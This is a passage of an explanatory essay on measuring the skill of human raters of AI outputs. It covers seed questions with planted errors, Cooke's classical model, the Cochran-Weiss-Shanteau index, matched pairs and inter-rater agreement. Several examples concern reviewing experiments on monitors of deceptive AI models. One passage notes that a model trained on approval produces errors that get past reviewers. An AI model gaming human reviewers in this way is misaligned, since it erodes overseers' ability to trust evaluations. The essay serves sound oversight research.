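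We also can't tell from a single accuracy figure exactly how many errors the specialists missed, but we can work out a range. They got 87 items right. If that included all 23 true items, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. If it included none of them, they caught 87. They therefore missed between 28 and 47 per cent of the errors. Anyone who runs such a test should report the share of flawed items a rater catches separately from the share of sound items the rater accepts.

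Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the labels. Where an agent disagreed with a specialist, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. There were three rounds, each with a better agent, and accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8 to 80.4, 85.3 and finally 90.9 per cent. The published breakdown of decisions matches the first of these rounds. Converted from percentages into items, it looks like this:

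| Specialist's first label | Agent's label | Items | Specialist right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists rejected the agent's wrong verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had initially been right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 items that both they and the agent had got wrong. A second look doesn't seem to have helped much unless the agent pointed out the problem.

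When Huang and colleagues later revealed the test items and explained how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3 per cent of the official answers. This suggests that most of the original mistakes were oversights rather than legitimate disagreements, although it is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong after seeing the edit that made it wrong.

In sandwiching, a single expert's unaided verdict is a weak answer key, which makes differences between raters look smaller than they are. Suppose the verdicts are yes or no, the key is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the raters'. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time will match the key on 74 per cent of items, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time will match it on 62 per cent, so a real gap of 20 points is measured as 12.

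### Cooke's classical model

The most thoroughly studied system for scoring experts on seed questions is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it on questions about volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. It applies to questions with numerical answers and produces weights for combining the experts' forecasts. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the procedure.

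Suppose the developer finds ten finished but unpublished experiments on tools that monitor AI models. For each experiment, three reviewers estimate what share of deceptive runs the tool caught. Each reviewer gives three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, and the reviewer is in effect claiming that the true answer will fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

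The *calibration score* measures how well that claim fits the results. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *p* the claimed share for an interval and *s* the share of true answers that fell in it, the organiser calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up *T* in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance, so it is close to 0 for someone whose ranges are clearly wrong.

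The *information score* measures how narrow a person's ranges are. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest range that covers everybody's estimates and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If *r* is the fraction of this range that an interval occupies, the information score is the average over questions of Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). Doubling the score roughly means halving the distance between a person's low and high numbers. Anyone can get a high information score by giving narrow ranges, even if the truth falls outside them, so the model multiplies it by the calibration score, which varies far more between people.

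Finally, anyone whose calibration score is below a *cutoff* gets a weight of zero. The scoring needs a cutoff to reward people for stating their real beliefs, but the theory doesn't determine where to put it. Organisers usually try different cutoffs and keep the one that gives the weighted group the best score on the seed questions. This example uses a cutoff of 0.05 and invented information scores.

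| Reviewer | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Grace | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Hugo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% |

For a new experiment whose result nobody knows, the group's forecast combines Finn's distribution, weighted at 80 per cent, with Grace's, weighted at 20 per cent. Grace is still in the group even though four of the ten answers fell outside Grace's ranges, which should miss only one time in ten. With only ten questions, bad luck could explain the extra misses.

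Real experts do worse than this example might suggest. In 49 studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts reached a calibration score of 0.05 on questions from their own fields. Most studies still had one or two experts who reached that score.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies. That comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, so a good result was to be expected. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to earlier comparisons and adds that they may also have favoured Cooke's method by measuring success as calibration times information, the same quantity used to set the weights.

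A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seeds and evaluate them on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed at a time and predicted it from the rest, and performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this method is unfair when there are few seeds, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. He split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights won 20 of 26 times. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 1 in 200. In the 2020 analysis, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80 per cent of the seeds and tested them on the remainder, and performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies.

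There is fairly good evidence that performance weights improve a group's forecasts. However, the gain came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

It is also much less clear that the method can identify the best individual. Cooke and colleagues took a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds and recalculated the experts' weights for every possible choice of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which seeds were included. This is a concern for a developer who wants to hire one reviewer out of five.

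Despite this instability, there is evidence that some experts were better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts were interchangeable by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If they had been, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Very low scores were especially hard to reproduce by shuffling, which suggests that a short test is better at finding bad experts than at ranking good ones.

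Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, raises a newer objection, which is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent when often they aren't. Suppose all ten monitoring experiments used the same AI model, and it was unusually easy to catch. Every reviewer's estimates would be too low on most of the questions, and the score would count ten pieces of evidence against them where there was closer to one. In simulations with 20 closely related seeds, about a quarter of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5 per cent should have. With 100 related seeds, the share rose to 68 per cent.

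Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this, so it is worth the extra effort to find seeds from unrelated sources. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and growth, 18 to 21 seeds provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

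Calleo's simulations also cast doubt on the value of tuning the cutoff. Weights without any cutoff reduced forecast error on new questions by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights, while weights with an optimised cutoff gained little or nothing. Correcting the scores for related seed questions made them more valid as measurements but didn't improve the forecasts.

Calibration may not be what a developer needs most from a rater. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) imagine two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, from 5 to 95 per cent. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is far too cautious. When she gives a probability below 50 per cent, it rains on 1 day in 100, and when she gives one above 50 per cent, it rains on 99 days in 100. Nane and Cooke criticise the Brier score, a measure based on squared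 error, because it favours the second forecaster. For someone who needs yes-or-no verdicts, though, the Brier score ranks the two correctly, since the second forecaster's verdicts would be correct 99 per cent of the time and the first's only 75 per cent. In the data from the 49 studies, experts whose middle estimates were close to the truth were only slightly more likely to be well calibrated.

### How many questions a test needs

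Short tests are common. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, let people evaluate videos about scientific papers only if they answered at least seven of ten background questions correctly. With that pass mark, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions has a 38 per cent chance of passing, and someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of failing.

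The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for a rater's real accuracy. If *a* is the share of *n* answers that were correct, the 95 per cent interval is

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a rater answers 8 out of 10 two-option questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 49 to 94 per cent, so they may be excellent or may be guessing. With 80 out of 100 correct, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent.

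Comparing two people takes more questions still. Suppose one rater is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula is

*n* = (1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)))² / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two accuracies and *m* is their average. It gives about 290 questions for each rater. At six minutes per proposal, that is 29 hours of work for each candidate. If a specialist needs three days to establish the right answer for one proposal, the answer key would take 870 days. Telling a 90 per cent rater from a 60 per cent rater takes only about 32 questions each, so for long proposals it is realistic to screen out weak reviewers but not to rank strong ones.

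Giving both raters the same questions can reduce the number needed. If only the better rater is right on 15 questions in every 100, and only the worse one is right on 5, about 155 shared questions are enough. Sharing questions also prevents one candidate from getting a harder set than another. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts accounted for less than 2 per cent. This measure mostly reflects whether people guessed too high or too low, so it understates the differences between experts, but a candidate who happened to get the hard questions would clearly have been at a disadvantage.

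When a developer tests many people, some may score well by luck. If each of 50 candidates is right 70 per cent of the time and answers 20 questions, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will score 18 or more. The developer might hire that person expecting 90 per cent accuracy and get only 70. The developer can avoid this mistake by retesting the top scorers on new questions and ignoring their first results.

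### Whether the skill carries over

Nobody can score a rater on questions without known answers, so researchers can only study how far skill carries over from one kind of checkable question to another. Skill seems to carry over between questions of the same kind, as the shuffling test suggests and as DellaVigna and Vivalt found for forecasts of social science experiments. It carries over less readily between subjects. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which Cooke and a colleague compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, but there was no significant difference on general knowledge, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the teachers' expertise.

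Even a small change of subject may affect how well a rater performs. In their pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on reports about models that look up documents before answering, and vice versa. An outsider would probably consider either specialist qualified for both, since both subjects belong to language-model research. These were pilot observations rather than measured error rates, but they fit Kahneman and Klein's view that people can be expert in some parts of their field but not others. Seed questions for reviewers of experiments on deceptive models should therefore be about such experiments.

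There is much less evidence about difficulty, which matters more here. The tests of the classical model split the seeds without regard to difficulty, so easy and hard questions ended up on both sides. A developer could do better by sorting seeds by how long it took to establish the answer, such as ten minutes, a day or a month. If the reviewers who do best on the ten-minute questions also do best on the one-day and one-month questions, it is more reasonable to expect them to do best on questions that nobody can settle. If the ranking doesn't hold between the one-day and one-month questions, the developer shouldn't trust it for harder ones.

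Such a comparison needs long tests. Suppose candidates' real accuracies average 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and skill carries over perfectly from one test to the other. Because of luck, their scores on two 20-question tests would still correlate at only about 0.5. With 100 questions per test, the correlation would be about 0.85. A weak correlation between two short tests is therefore little evidence that skill fails to transfer.

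Seed questions probably overstate raters' competence, because questions with known answers tend to be clear-cut. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own errors, which training on approval optimises to get past reviewers. For example, a researcher who plants an error by deleting a control condition from a proposal may leave in a later paragraph that refers to the missing comparison. Including real model mistakes that earlier reviewers approved would help, though such a collection will make those reviewers look worse than they are.

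Failing these tests is therefore more informative than passing them. A reviewer who overlooks missing controls in simple proposals will probably miss them in difficult ones, but finding them in simple proposals doesn't show that a reviewer would also find them in difficult ones.

### Leaked and recognisable items

A seed question measures skill only if the rater has to work out the answer. If a rater with real accuracy *a* recognises a share *k* of the seeds and gets those right, they will score *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and recognises 30 per cent of the seeds will score 72 per cent, which looks like an improvement in skill.

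Raters may recognise a seed because they have seen it before, heard about it from a colleague, or read the published result of the experiment. If they use an AI model, it may have the answer in its training data or find it online. Huang and colleagues waited about a month before asking their specialists to label claims again, so that the specialists would remember less.

Raters may also recognise planted errors by their style. An edited sentence may be shorter than its neighbours or use a different term for the same thing. The developer can check for this by asking people to pick out the planted items without judging whether they are correct. If they do better than chance, the items need revising. When four-fifths of the planted items are wrong, as in DeepFact, a rater who works this out can also score well by objecting to everything that looks planted.

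The simplest safeguard against leaks is to keep writing new seed questions and to compare each rater's accuracy on old and new ones of similar difficulty. If a rater gets 85 per cent of the old questions right and 65 per cent of the new ones, the old questions have probably leaked, and the developer should use the 65 per cent figure.

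## Testing whether a rater separates good work from bad, consistently

Seed questions take a lot of effort to prepare because somebody has to establish the right answers. An easier test is to have raters score the same proposals twice, which requires only their scores. Competent raters should score good and bad proposals differently, and should give a proposal roughly the same score when they see it again. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined these requirements into a single number, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. It is good at identifying people who score haphazardly, but it can't distinguish a good judge from someone who carefully applies an irrelevant rule.

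### The rater as a measuring instrument

Weiss and Shanteau think of a judge as a measuring instrument. A kitchen scale is useful if it shows different weights for an apple and a melon, and the same weight when someone puts the apple back on it. *Who's the Best?* (2014) calls these properties discrimination and consistency. It adds a third, validity, which is usually hard to establish because that requires ground truth. A scale that always reads 200 grams too high discriminates and is consistent, but it isn't valid because its readings are wrong.

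A rater can easily achieve either discrimination or consistency alone without judging the answers well. A rater who gives every answer a 5 is perfectly consistent, and one who gives 1s and 10s at random seems to see large differences between answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that anyone can trade one property for the other, but achieving both takes accurate evaluation. The index therefore divides discrimination by inconsistency.

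Weiss and Shanteau originally left open how to measure the two. Studies with numerical scores usually take both from analysis of variance, a standard method for splitting the variation in a set of scores by its source. Suppose a rater scores *n* answers *k* times each. If *x* is a single score, *m* the rater's average score for that answer and *M* the average of all the rater's scores, then

discrimination = *k* × Σ(*m* − *M*)² / (*n* − 1), summed over the answers

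inconsistency = Σ(*x* − *m*)² / (*n*(*k* − 1)), summed over every score

CWS index = discrimination / inconsistency

Statisticians call this fraction an F-ratio. Its top is the mean square between items, and its bottom is the mean square within repeats. The statistician William Cochran had separately proposed using an F-ratio to compare response instruments, so Weiss and Shanteau put his initial in the name.

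### Three raters and four answers

Suppose three new raters, A, B and C, score four answers from 1 to 10 and score them again a month later. The top row shows the true order of quality, which the developer doesn't know.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True order | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | | | |
| Rater A | 8, 7 | 3, 4 | 6, 6 | 2, 1 | 14.1 | 0.375 | 37.7 |
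| Rater B | 9, 5 | 4, 7 | 8, 3 | 2, 6 | 3.0 | 8.25 | 0.36 |
| Rater C | 9, 9 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 8, 8 | 23.1 | 0.125 | 185 |

Rater A's average scores for the four answers are 7.5, 3.5, 6 and 1.5, which average 4.625. The squared distances from that overall average add up to 21.19. Multiplying by 2, because each answer has two scores, and dividing by 3 gives a discrimination of 14.1. Rater A changed three scores by one point each, and each change adds 0.5 to the inconsistency sum. Dividing the total of 1.5 by 4 gives an inconsistency of 0.375. Discrimination divided by inconsistency is 37.7.

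A rater whose scores were pure noise would typically get an index near 1, so Rater B's 0.36 is no evidence that B can tell the answers apart. Rater C scores answers by their length. Answer 4 is the worst but also one of the longest, and C gives it an 8 both times. C's index is still about five times A's, because the formula doesn't use the true order of the answers. If Rater A reversed the scale, giving the best answer the lowest score, A's index would still be 37.7.

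The index would also rank Anna, who approves any proposal with a long appendix, above Ben, who is more accurate. Anna repeated every verdict, so her inconsistency is zero and her index is infinite. Ben changed six verdicts, so his index could be no higher than about 2.5.

A rater with a low index may still know something. Rater B's average scores of 7, 5.5, 5.5 and 4 put the best answer first and the worst last, which is a better order than C's. With so few scores, that may be luck. Still, averaging the scores of several raters like B might work better than using raters who all reward length.

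The index measures reliability on an unusual scale. The formula (index − 1)/(index + *k* − 1) converts it to the intraclass correlation, a common reliability statistic that equals 1 when a rater's repeated scores are identical. Rater A's 37.7 becomes 0.95 and Rater C's 185 becomes 0.99, a much smaller gap.

### Setting up the test

Every candidate has to score the same items under essentially the same conditions so that the developer can compare their indexes. The developer picks perhaps 20 proposals from the real work, mixes them with others and shows them again later in a different order, without telling the candidates that any will repeat. Repeating only some of the items keeps the workload down. In *Identification of occupational therapy clinical expertise*, Rassafiani, Ziviani and colleagues (2009) asked therapists to make treatment decisions about 110 cases of children with cerebral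 palsy, and repeated 20 of them.

The delay should be long enough for raters to forget their scores. For long documents, a month seems reasonable, which is what Huang and colleagues allowed. Raters also shouldn't get feedback on the repeated items in between, because a rater who learns from it ought to change their scores.

Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, object that repeated questions take a lot of time. At six minutes per proposal, scoring 20 proposals twice would take each candidate four hours. That is a lot to ask of a busy researcher, but much less work than producing an answer key. Lee and colleagues also say that tests of this kind rely on known answers to the discrimination questions. The CWS formula doesn't need them, because it measures only how far apart a rater's own scores are.

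### Evidence from experts and novices

Much of the early evidence came from comparing groups that researchers already believed differed in skill. According to Weiss and colleagues, the original 2003 paper by Weiss and Shanteau used existing data from fields including medicine, auditing and personnel selection to show that the index can separate experts from novices. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) had reported similar group differences among auditors, and subtler differences between subspecialties of agricultural judges.

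These comparisons only work if the researchers already know who the experts are. Weiss and colleagues accept that this is circular but think it is unavoidable in early research. The comparisons also don't address the developer's problem of choosing among five professionals.

Professionals differ in how consistent their judgments are. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, with five appearing twice. The two estimates for the same case differed by more than 10 percentage points 38 per cent of the time. Consistency also varies between professions. Feldon's *Expertise* reports that when expert weather forecasters saw the same information twice, their predictions correlated at 0.98, compared with only 0.40 for stockbrokers. This fits Kahneman and Klein's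 account of which jobs let people learn from experience.

Some studies used training as the standard. Weiss and colleagues cite one in which 58 professionals from four professions read job descriptions and judged how likely the staff were to complain of upper limb disorders. Ergonomists, who had specialised training, had higher indexes than every other group, though their lead over occupational health advisers was not statistically significant. They also scored higher than 148 students taking an introductory course. The index rose with the level of training but not with years of experience.

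Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006), in *People who judge people*, tested occupational therapy students before and after they learned to prioritise clients, and found that the students' indexes rose considerably. Students with higher indexes before the training tended to get better course grades, which matters more for selection because the grades came from outside the test. Among Rassafiani's 18 therapists, all with more than five years of relevant experience, the index separated a consistent and discriminating group from one that was neither. The two groups had similar lengths of experience but chose different treatments. The comparison didn't establish which group's treatments were better for the children.

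Weiss (2007), in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, calculated the index for air traffic control from the time that aircraft took to cross a simulated sector. Experts made too few errors for an error count to show much difference between them, but the index still showed improvement with practice. It also fell when there were more aircraft to handle, as expected if it measures performance. In later, more realistic simulations with professional controllers, high scores went with fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together.

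This is encouraging for anyone whose best raters all get full marks on easy seed questions. But Weiss and colleagues write that researchers only eventually settled on crossing time as the best variable for the index. Anyone who tries several variables and keeps the one that gives sensible results will probably overestimate how well the index would have worked on the first try. A developer choosing among overall scores, rubric scores and preferences would face the same temptation.

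*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009) reports a clear failure of the index. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in various weather scenarios. Their scores on the index did not differ significantly between groups and were unrelated to flight experience. Qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but geography students were the most consistent.

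Pauley and colleagues then added a blocking task to make people rely less on memory, and tested qualified pilots again. This time the index was related to flight experience, and they concluded that the adapted test was more valid. That is plausible, but the study included no geography students, so it didn't show that the adapted test could distinguish pilots from people who had never flown. Flight experience is also a doubtful standard, because experience predicts accuracy only weakly in other fields.

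### Tests against known answers

A stronger test compares the index with accuracy on tasks that have right answers. Weiss and colleagues did this for mental arithmetic and golf, without using the right answers to calculate the index.

In the arithmetic experiment, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for 3 or 5 seconds, and students had 30 seconds to answer. They earned a bonus for getting within 5 per cent of the correct answer. Addition and multiplication each had 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, and students answered every problem twice, so each student's scores were based on up to 768 answers.

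In the golf experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a taped cross from nine places between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. Each golfer hit two blocks of 21 putts. Weiss and colleagues calculated the index from how far the ball travelled, and measured accuracy by how far from the cross it stopped. They then ranked the golfers in several ways and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

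| Rankings compared | Arithmetic | Golf |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index and average error | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Closeness to the group's average answer and average error | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| CWS index and correlation with the right answers | 0.86 | Not reported |
| Closeness to the group's average answer and correlation with the right answers | 0.50 | Not reported |

The index was a moderately good guide to who made the smallest errors. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. If a developer picked two participants at random and hired the one with the higher index, they would get the more accurate person about two times in three for arithmetic and three times in four for golf, compared with one in two by chance. With so few participants, the real correlations could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.75 for arithmetic and 0.17 to 0.90 for golf.

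Comparing people with the group's average answer worked better on both tasks, although the whole group could be wrong. However, average error may be the wrong standard for some kinds of rating. A student whose answers are all 20 per cent too high makes large errors but still ranks the sums correctly. Correlation with the right answers doesn't penalise this kind of error, and by that standard the index did much better than closeness to the group. This suggests that the index suits preference judgments better than rubric scores.

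Both tasks probably make the index look more reliable than it would be for judging research proposals. The students and golfers knew exactly what they were trying to do, and the golfers could see where each ball stopped. A golfer could in principle get a high index by hitting every putt half a metre too far, but would see the error and correct it. Raters of research proposals get no such feedback, and they can consistently follow many misleading cues, such as length, tone and formatting.

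Mellers and colleagues started instead with people who had already proved accurate. They tested superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of participants in forecasting tournaments about world events, alongside ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. Participants put numbers on phrases such as "almost certain" and "almost impossible" when attached to different events. Consistent people gave a phrase a similar meaning whatever the event, and discriminating people put the extreme phrases far apart. Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on both measures. This supports the idea that accurate people tend to be consistent and discriminating, but it doesn't show the reverse.

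None of these studies involved people rating AI outputs. Lee and colleagues listed livestock judging, auditing, hiring, medical assessment, aviation, and oil and gas as the fields in which researchers had measured expertise by discrimination and consistency. It is unclear whether anyone has since published a study applying the CWS index to raters of AI outputs, so a developer who used the index would rely on evidence from quite different work.

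### Unstable scores and the choice of items

Dividing by inconsistency makes the index very sensitive when a rater barely changes their scores. Rater C changed only one score, from 3 to 4. If C had changed it to 5, the index would have dropped from 185 to 44. If C had left it at 3, the calculation would have required dividing by zero. In the arithmetic experiment, one student had a far higher average index than anyone else. Weiss and colleagues compared ranks rather than raw indexes, which limited that student's influence on the result.

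Four answers are too few to show whether A's index really differs from C's. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for A's index runs from about 4 to 570, and for C's from about 19 to 2,800. With 20 answers scored twice, an index of 10 would have an interval of about 4 to 25, which is still wide but enough to show that the rater isn't scoring at random. The developer can also use a finer scale, so that fewer repeat scores are identical, or report the intraclass correlation, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the index can be infinite.

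The choice of items matters just as much. If a rater's settled opinions of the answers have a standard deviation of *s*, and their scores vary randomly from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of *e*, the index will be around

1 + *k*(*s*/*e*)²

If *e* is 1 point and the rater scores everything twice, the index will be around 19 for a mixture of excellent and hopeless answers, where *s* is 3. It will be around 3 for answers that are all fairly good, where *s* is 1, even though the rater is just as careful. One of the best students in the arithmetic experiment had an index of 17 for adding two-digit numbers and 41 for the harder job of adding two-digit to three-digit numbers, perhaps because the sums were more widely spread.

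Giving all candidates the same items makes the comparison fair, but the items may still be too easy to tell apart. Nearly everyone can separate hopeless proposals from excellent ones, so a set full of both will give nearly everyone a high index. A developer whose raters mostly choose between two decent proposals should test them on decent proposals and accept lower indexes. Measures of agreement between raters similarly depend on how much the items vary in quality.

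### Remembered answers and tasks that happen once

A rater who gives a proposal a 6 for no good reason and remembers it a week later will probably give it a 6 again, which makes a guess look like a consistent judgment. Pauley and colleagues tried to prevent this with their blocking task, and the problem is likely to be worse with AI-written proposals that have memorable titles. The developer can hide the repeats among more items, wait longer before showing them, or change the title and other details that don't affect quality, but none of these precautions will work if raters keep notes.

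If a rater gives a piece of work a different score after the developer changes its surface details, the developer has to decide whether the rater was inconsistent or the change affected the quality. Comparing repeats with and without such changes can help. If raters are much more consistent on the unchanged versions, they are either remembering their scores or reacting to details that shouldn't matter.

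The index also penalises people for improving. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a missing control condition in March, spots the problem in June and lowers the score from 8 to 3. The index records a large inconsistency, although the second judgment is better. A general change in strictness also lowers the index. A rater who gives four answers 9, 5, 7 and 3 the first time and 7, 3, 5 and 1 the second has an index of only 6.7, even though the order and the gaps between the answers haven't changed. If the job requires only a ranking, the developer can subtract each occasion's average from its scores before calculating the index.

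Some tasks can't be repeated in any meaningful way. Weiss and colleagues restrict the method to behaviour that people can repeat and an analyst can quantify, and the analyst must be willing to treat observations from different times as comparable. A red-teamer who has discovered how to get past a model's defences can't discover it again next month. The developer could hide similar flaws in several models and record how long the red-teamer takes to find each one, but differences between the models would then count as inconsistency in the red-teamer. The index is easier to use on the other half of a red-teamer's job, assessing how risky an output is.

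### Why consistency can reward the wrong rule

The most serious problem, which Rater C shows, is that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a high index without being competent, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars but whose predictions have no connection with reality. Such a person might well get a higher index than an honest researcher struggling with a difficult proposal.

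Weiss and colleagues reply that a high index is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They advise analysts to use knowledge of the field to pick a variable that captures the core of the task. In air traffic control, this meant finding the right thing to time. The advice doesn't help much with raters, because the developer may already have the right variable, an overall quality score, but Rater C still bases that score on length.

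Selecting raters by the index could make the problem worse. The students and golfers knew nothing about the index and were trying to be accurate, so their discrimination and consistency were by-products of that effort. Raters who learn that their pay depends on the index have a reason to adopt a simple rule and stick to it, such as scoring proposals by page count, which is also much quicker than reading them. It therefore seems safer to use the index for occasional, unannounced screening than to base bonuses on it.

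### Catching Rater C with matched pairs

The developer can catch Rater C by changing an answer's length but not its quality. This produces a *matched pair*, two versions of the same answer that differ in one irrelevant feature. The rater scores both versions some weeks apart, mixed in with other work. A competent rater should give them about the same score.

Suppose the developer pads each of the four answers with repetition that adds no new content.

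| | Scores for plain versions | Scores for padded versions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 7, 4, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 6, 1 | 0 |
| Rater C | 9, 2, 3, 8 | 10, 6, 7, 10 | +2.75 |

The developer can use the inconsistency figure from the repeats, *W*, to judge whether a difference is more than noise. With *p* matched pairs, the average difference has a standard error of about √(2*W*/*p*). For Rater C this is 0.25 points, so a difference of 2.75 is far too large to be chance. For Rater B it is about 2 points, and reducing it to half a point would take 66 pairs, so it makes sense to screen out very inconsistent raters with the index first, then give matched pairs to those who remain.

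Unlike seed questions, matched pairs don't require anyone to know how good the original answer is. Even if no one can tell whether the forty-page proposal would settle its research question, a copy with headings and bullet points added would settle it exactly as well. The developer can therefore test raters on the hardest proposals instead of hoping that skill on easy ones carries over.

A rater who gives everything a 5 would also pass the length test, so the developer should add pairs that differ in substance but look alike. One version of a proposal might include a paragraph describing a control condition, and the other might replace it with an equally long paragraph about data storage. The developer needs to be confident that the change makes the proposal worse, but doesn't need to know whether the original was good. Rater A should mark the altered version down, and Rater C will probably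 give both versions the same score.

Some evidence suggests that raters' reactions to irrelevant features are worth measuring. When *Performance-based assessment of expertise* applied the index to personnel selection, irrelevant attributes were more informative than relevant ones. Expertise may partly involve knowing what to ignore, and a test that covers only relevant features would not measure this skill.

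It is hard to edit an answer's style without also changing its quality. Formatting is the easiest feature to change, because the words can stay the same. Padding can make an answer worse by burying the main point, so a rater who takes off half a point for it may be right. Tone is the hardest, because changing it can change the claim. "This will detect deception" is a stronger claim than "this may detect deception", and a good rater should treat it differently if the evidence doesn't support it. The developer can ask a second person to list the claims in each version, then discard any pair whose lists differ. That person only has to recognise the claims, not judge whether they are true.

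Raters may also give both versions of an answer the same score because they recognize the second one. The developer can avoid this by showing each rater only one version of each answer, chosen at random, and comparing the rater's average score for padded answers with their average for plain ones. This method needs more ratings to be as precise, because the answers themselves differ in quality. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across answers, the difference between the averages for 20 padded and 20 plain answers would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for Rater A, who scored both versions of 20 answers.

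Matched pairs can reveal only the scoring rules that the developer thinks to test. If Rater C scored by technical vocabulary instead of length, padding the answers with plain repetition might reveal nothing. The rater's ordinary scores can suggest what to test. For example, if scores rise steeply with the number of citations, the developer can add superfluous citations to some answers and see whether their scores rise too. This test is needed because proposals with more citations may really be better. The developer should also watch how the model's outputs change after training on a rater's scores. If appendices start getting longer for no apparent reason, the developer should test whether raters reward longer appendices.

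## Measuring agreement between raters and what it hides

Repeated items test raters one at a time. A developer can also give the same proposals to several raters and check whether they agree, which doesn't require an answer key or make any rater repeat work. Menzner and Leidner (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026) note that this check can reveal unclear guidelines or systematic differences between raters, but that agreement doesn't prove the labels are valid. Agreement also describes a pair or panel as a whole, so it doesn't measure any one person's skill.

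Several of the clearest demonstrations of how agreement can mislead come from recent studies that used AI models as raters. These studies are good evidence about the statistics, because the formulas are the same whoever supplies the ratings, but they don't show how often people make the same mistakes.

### Four ways to calculate agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *P* is the observed agreement, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of outputs that each rater calls unsafe, then

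*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

kappa = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

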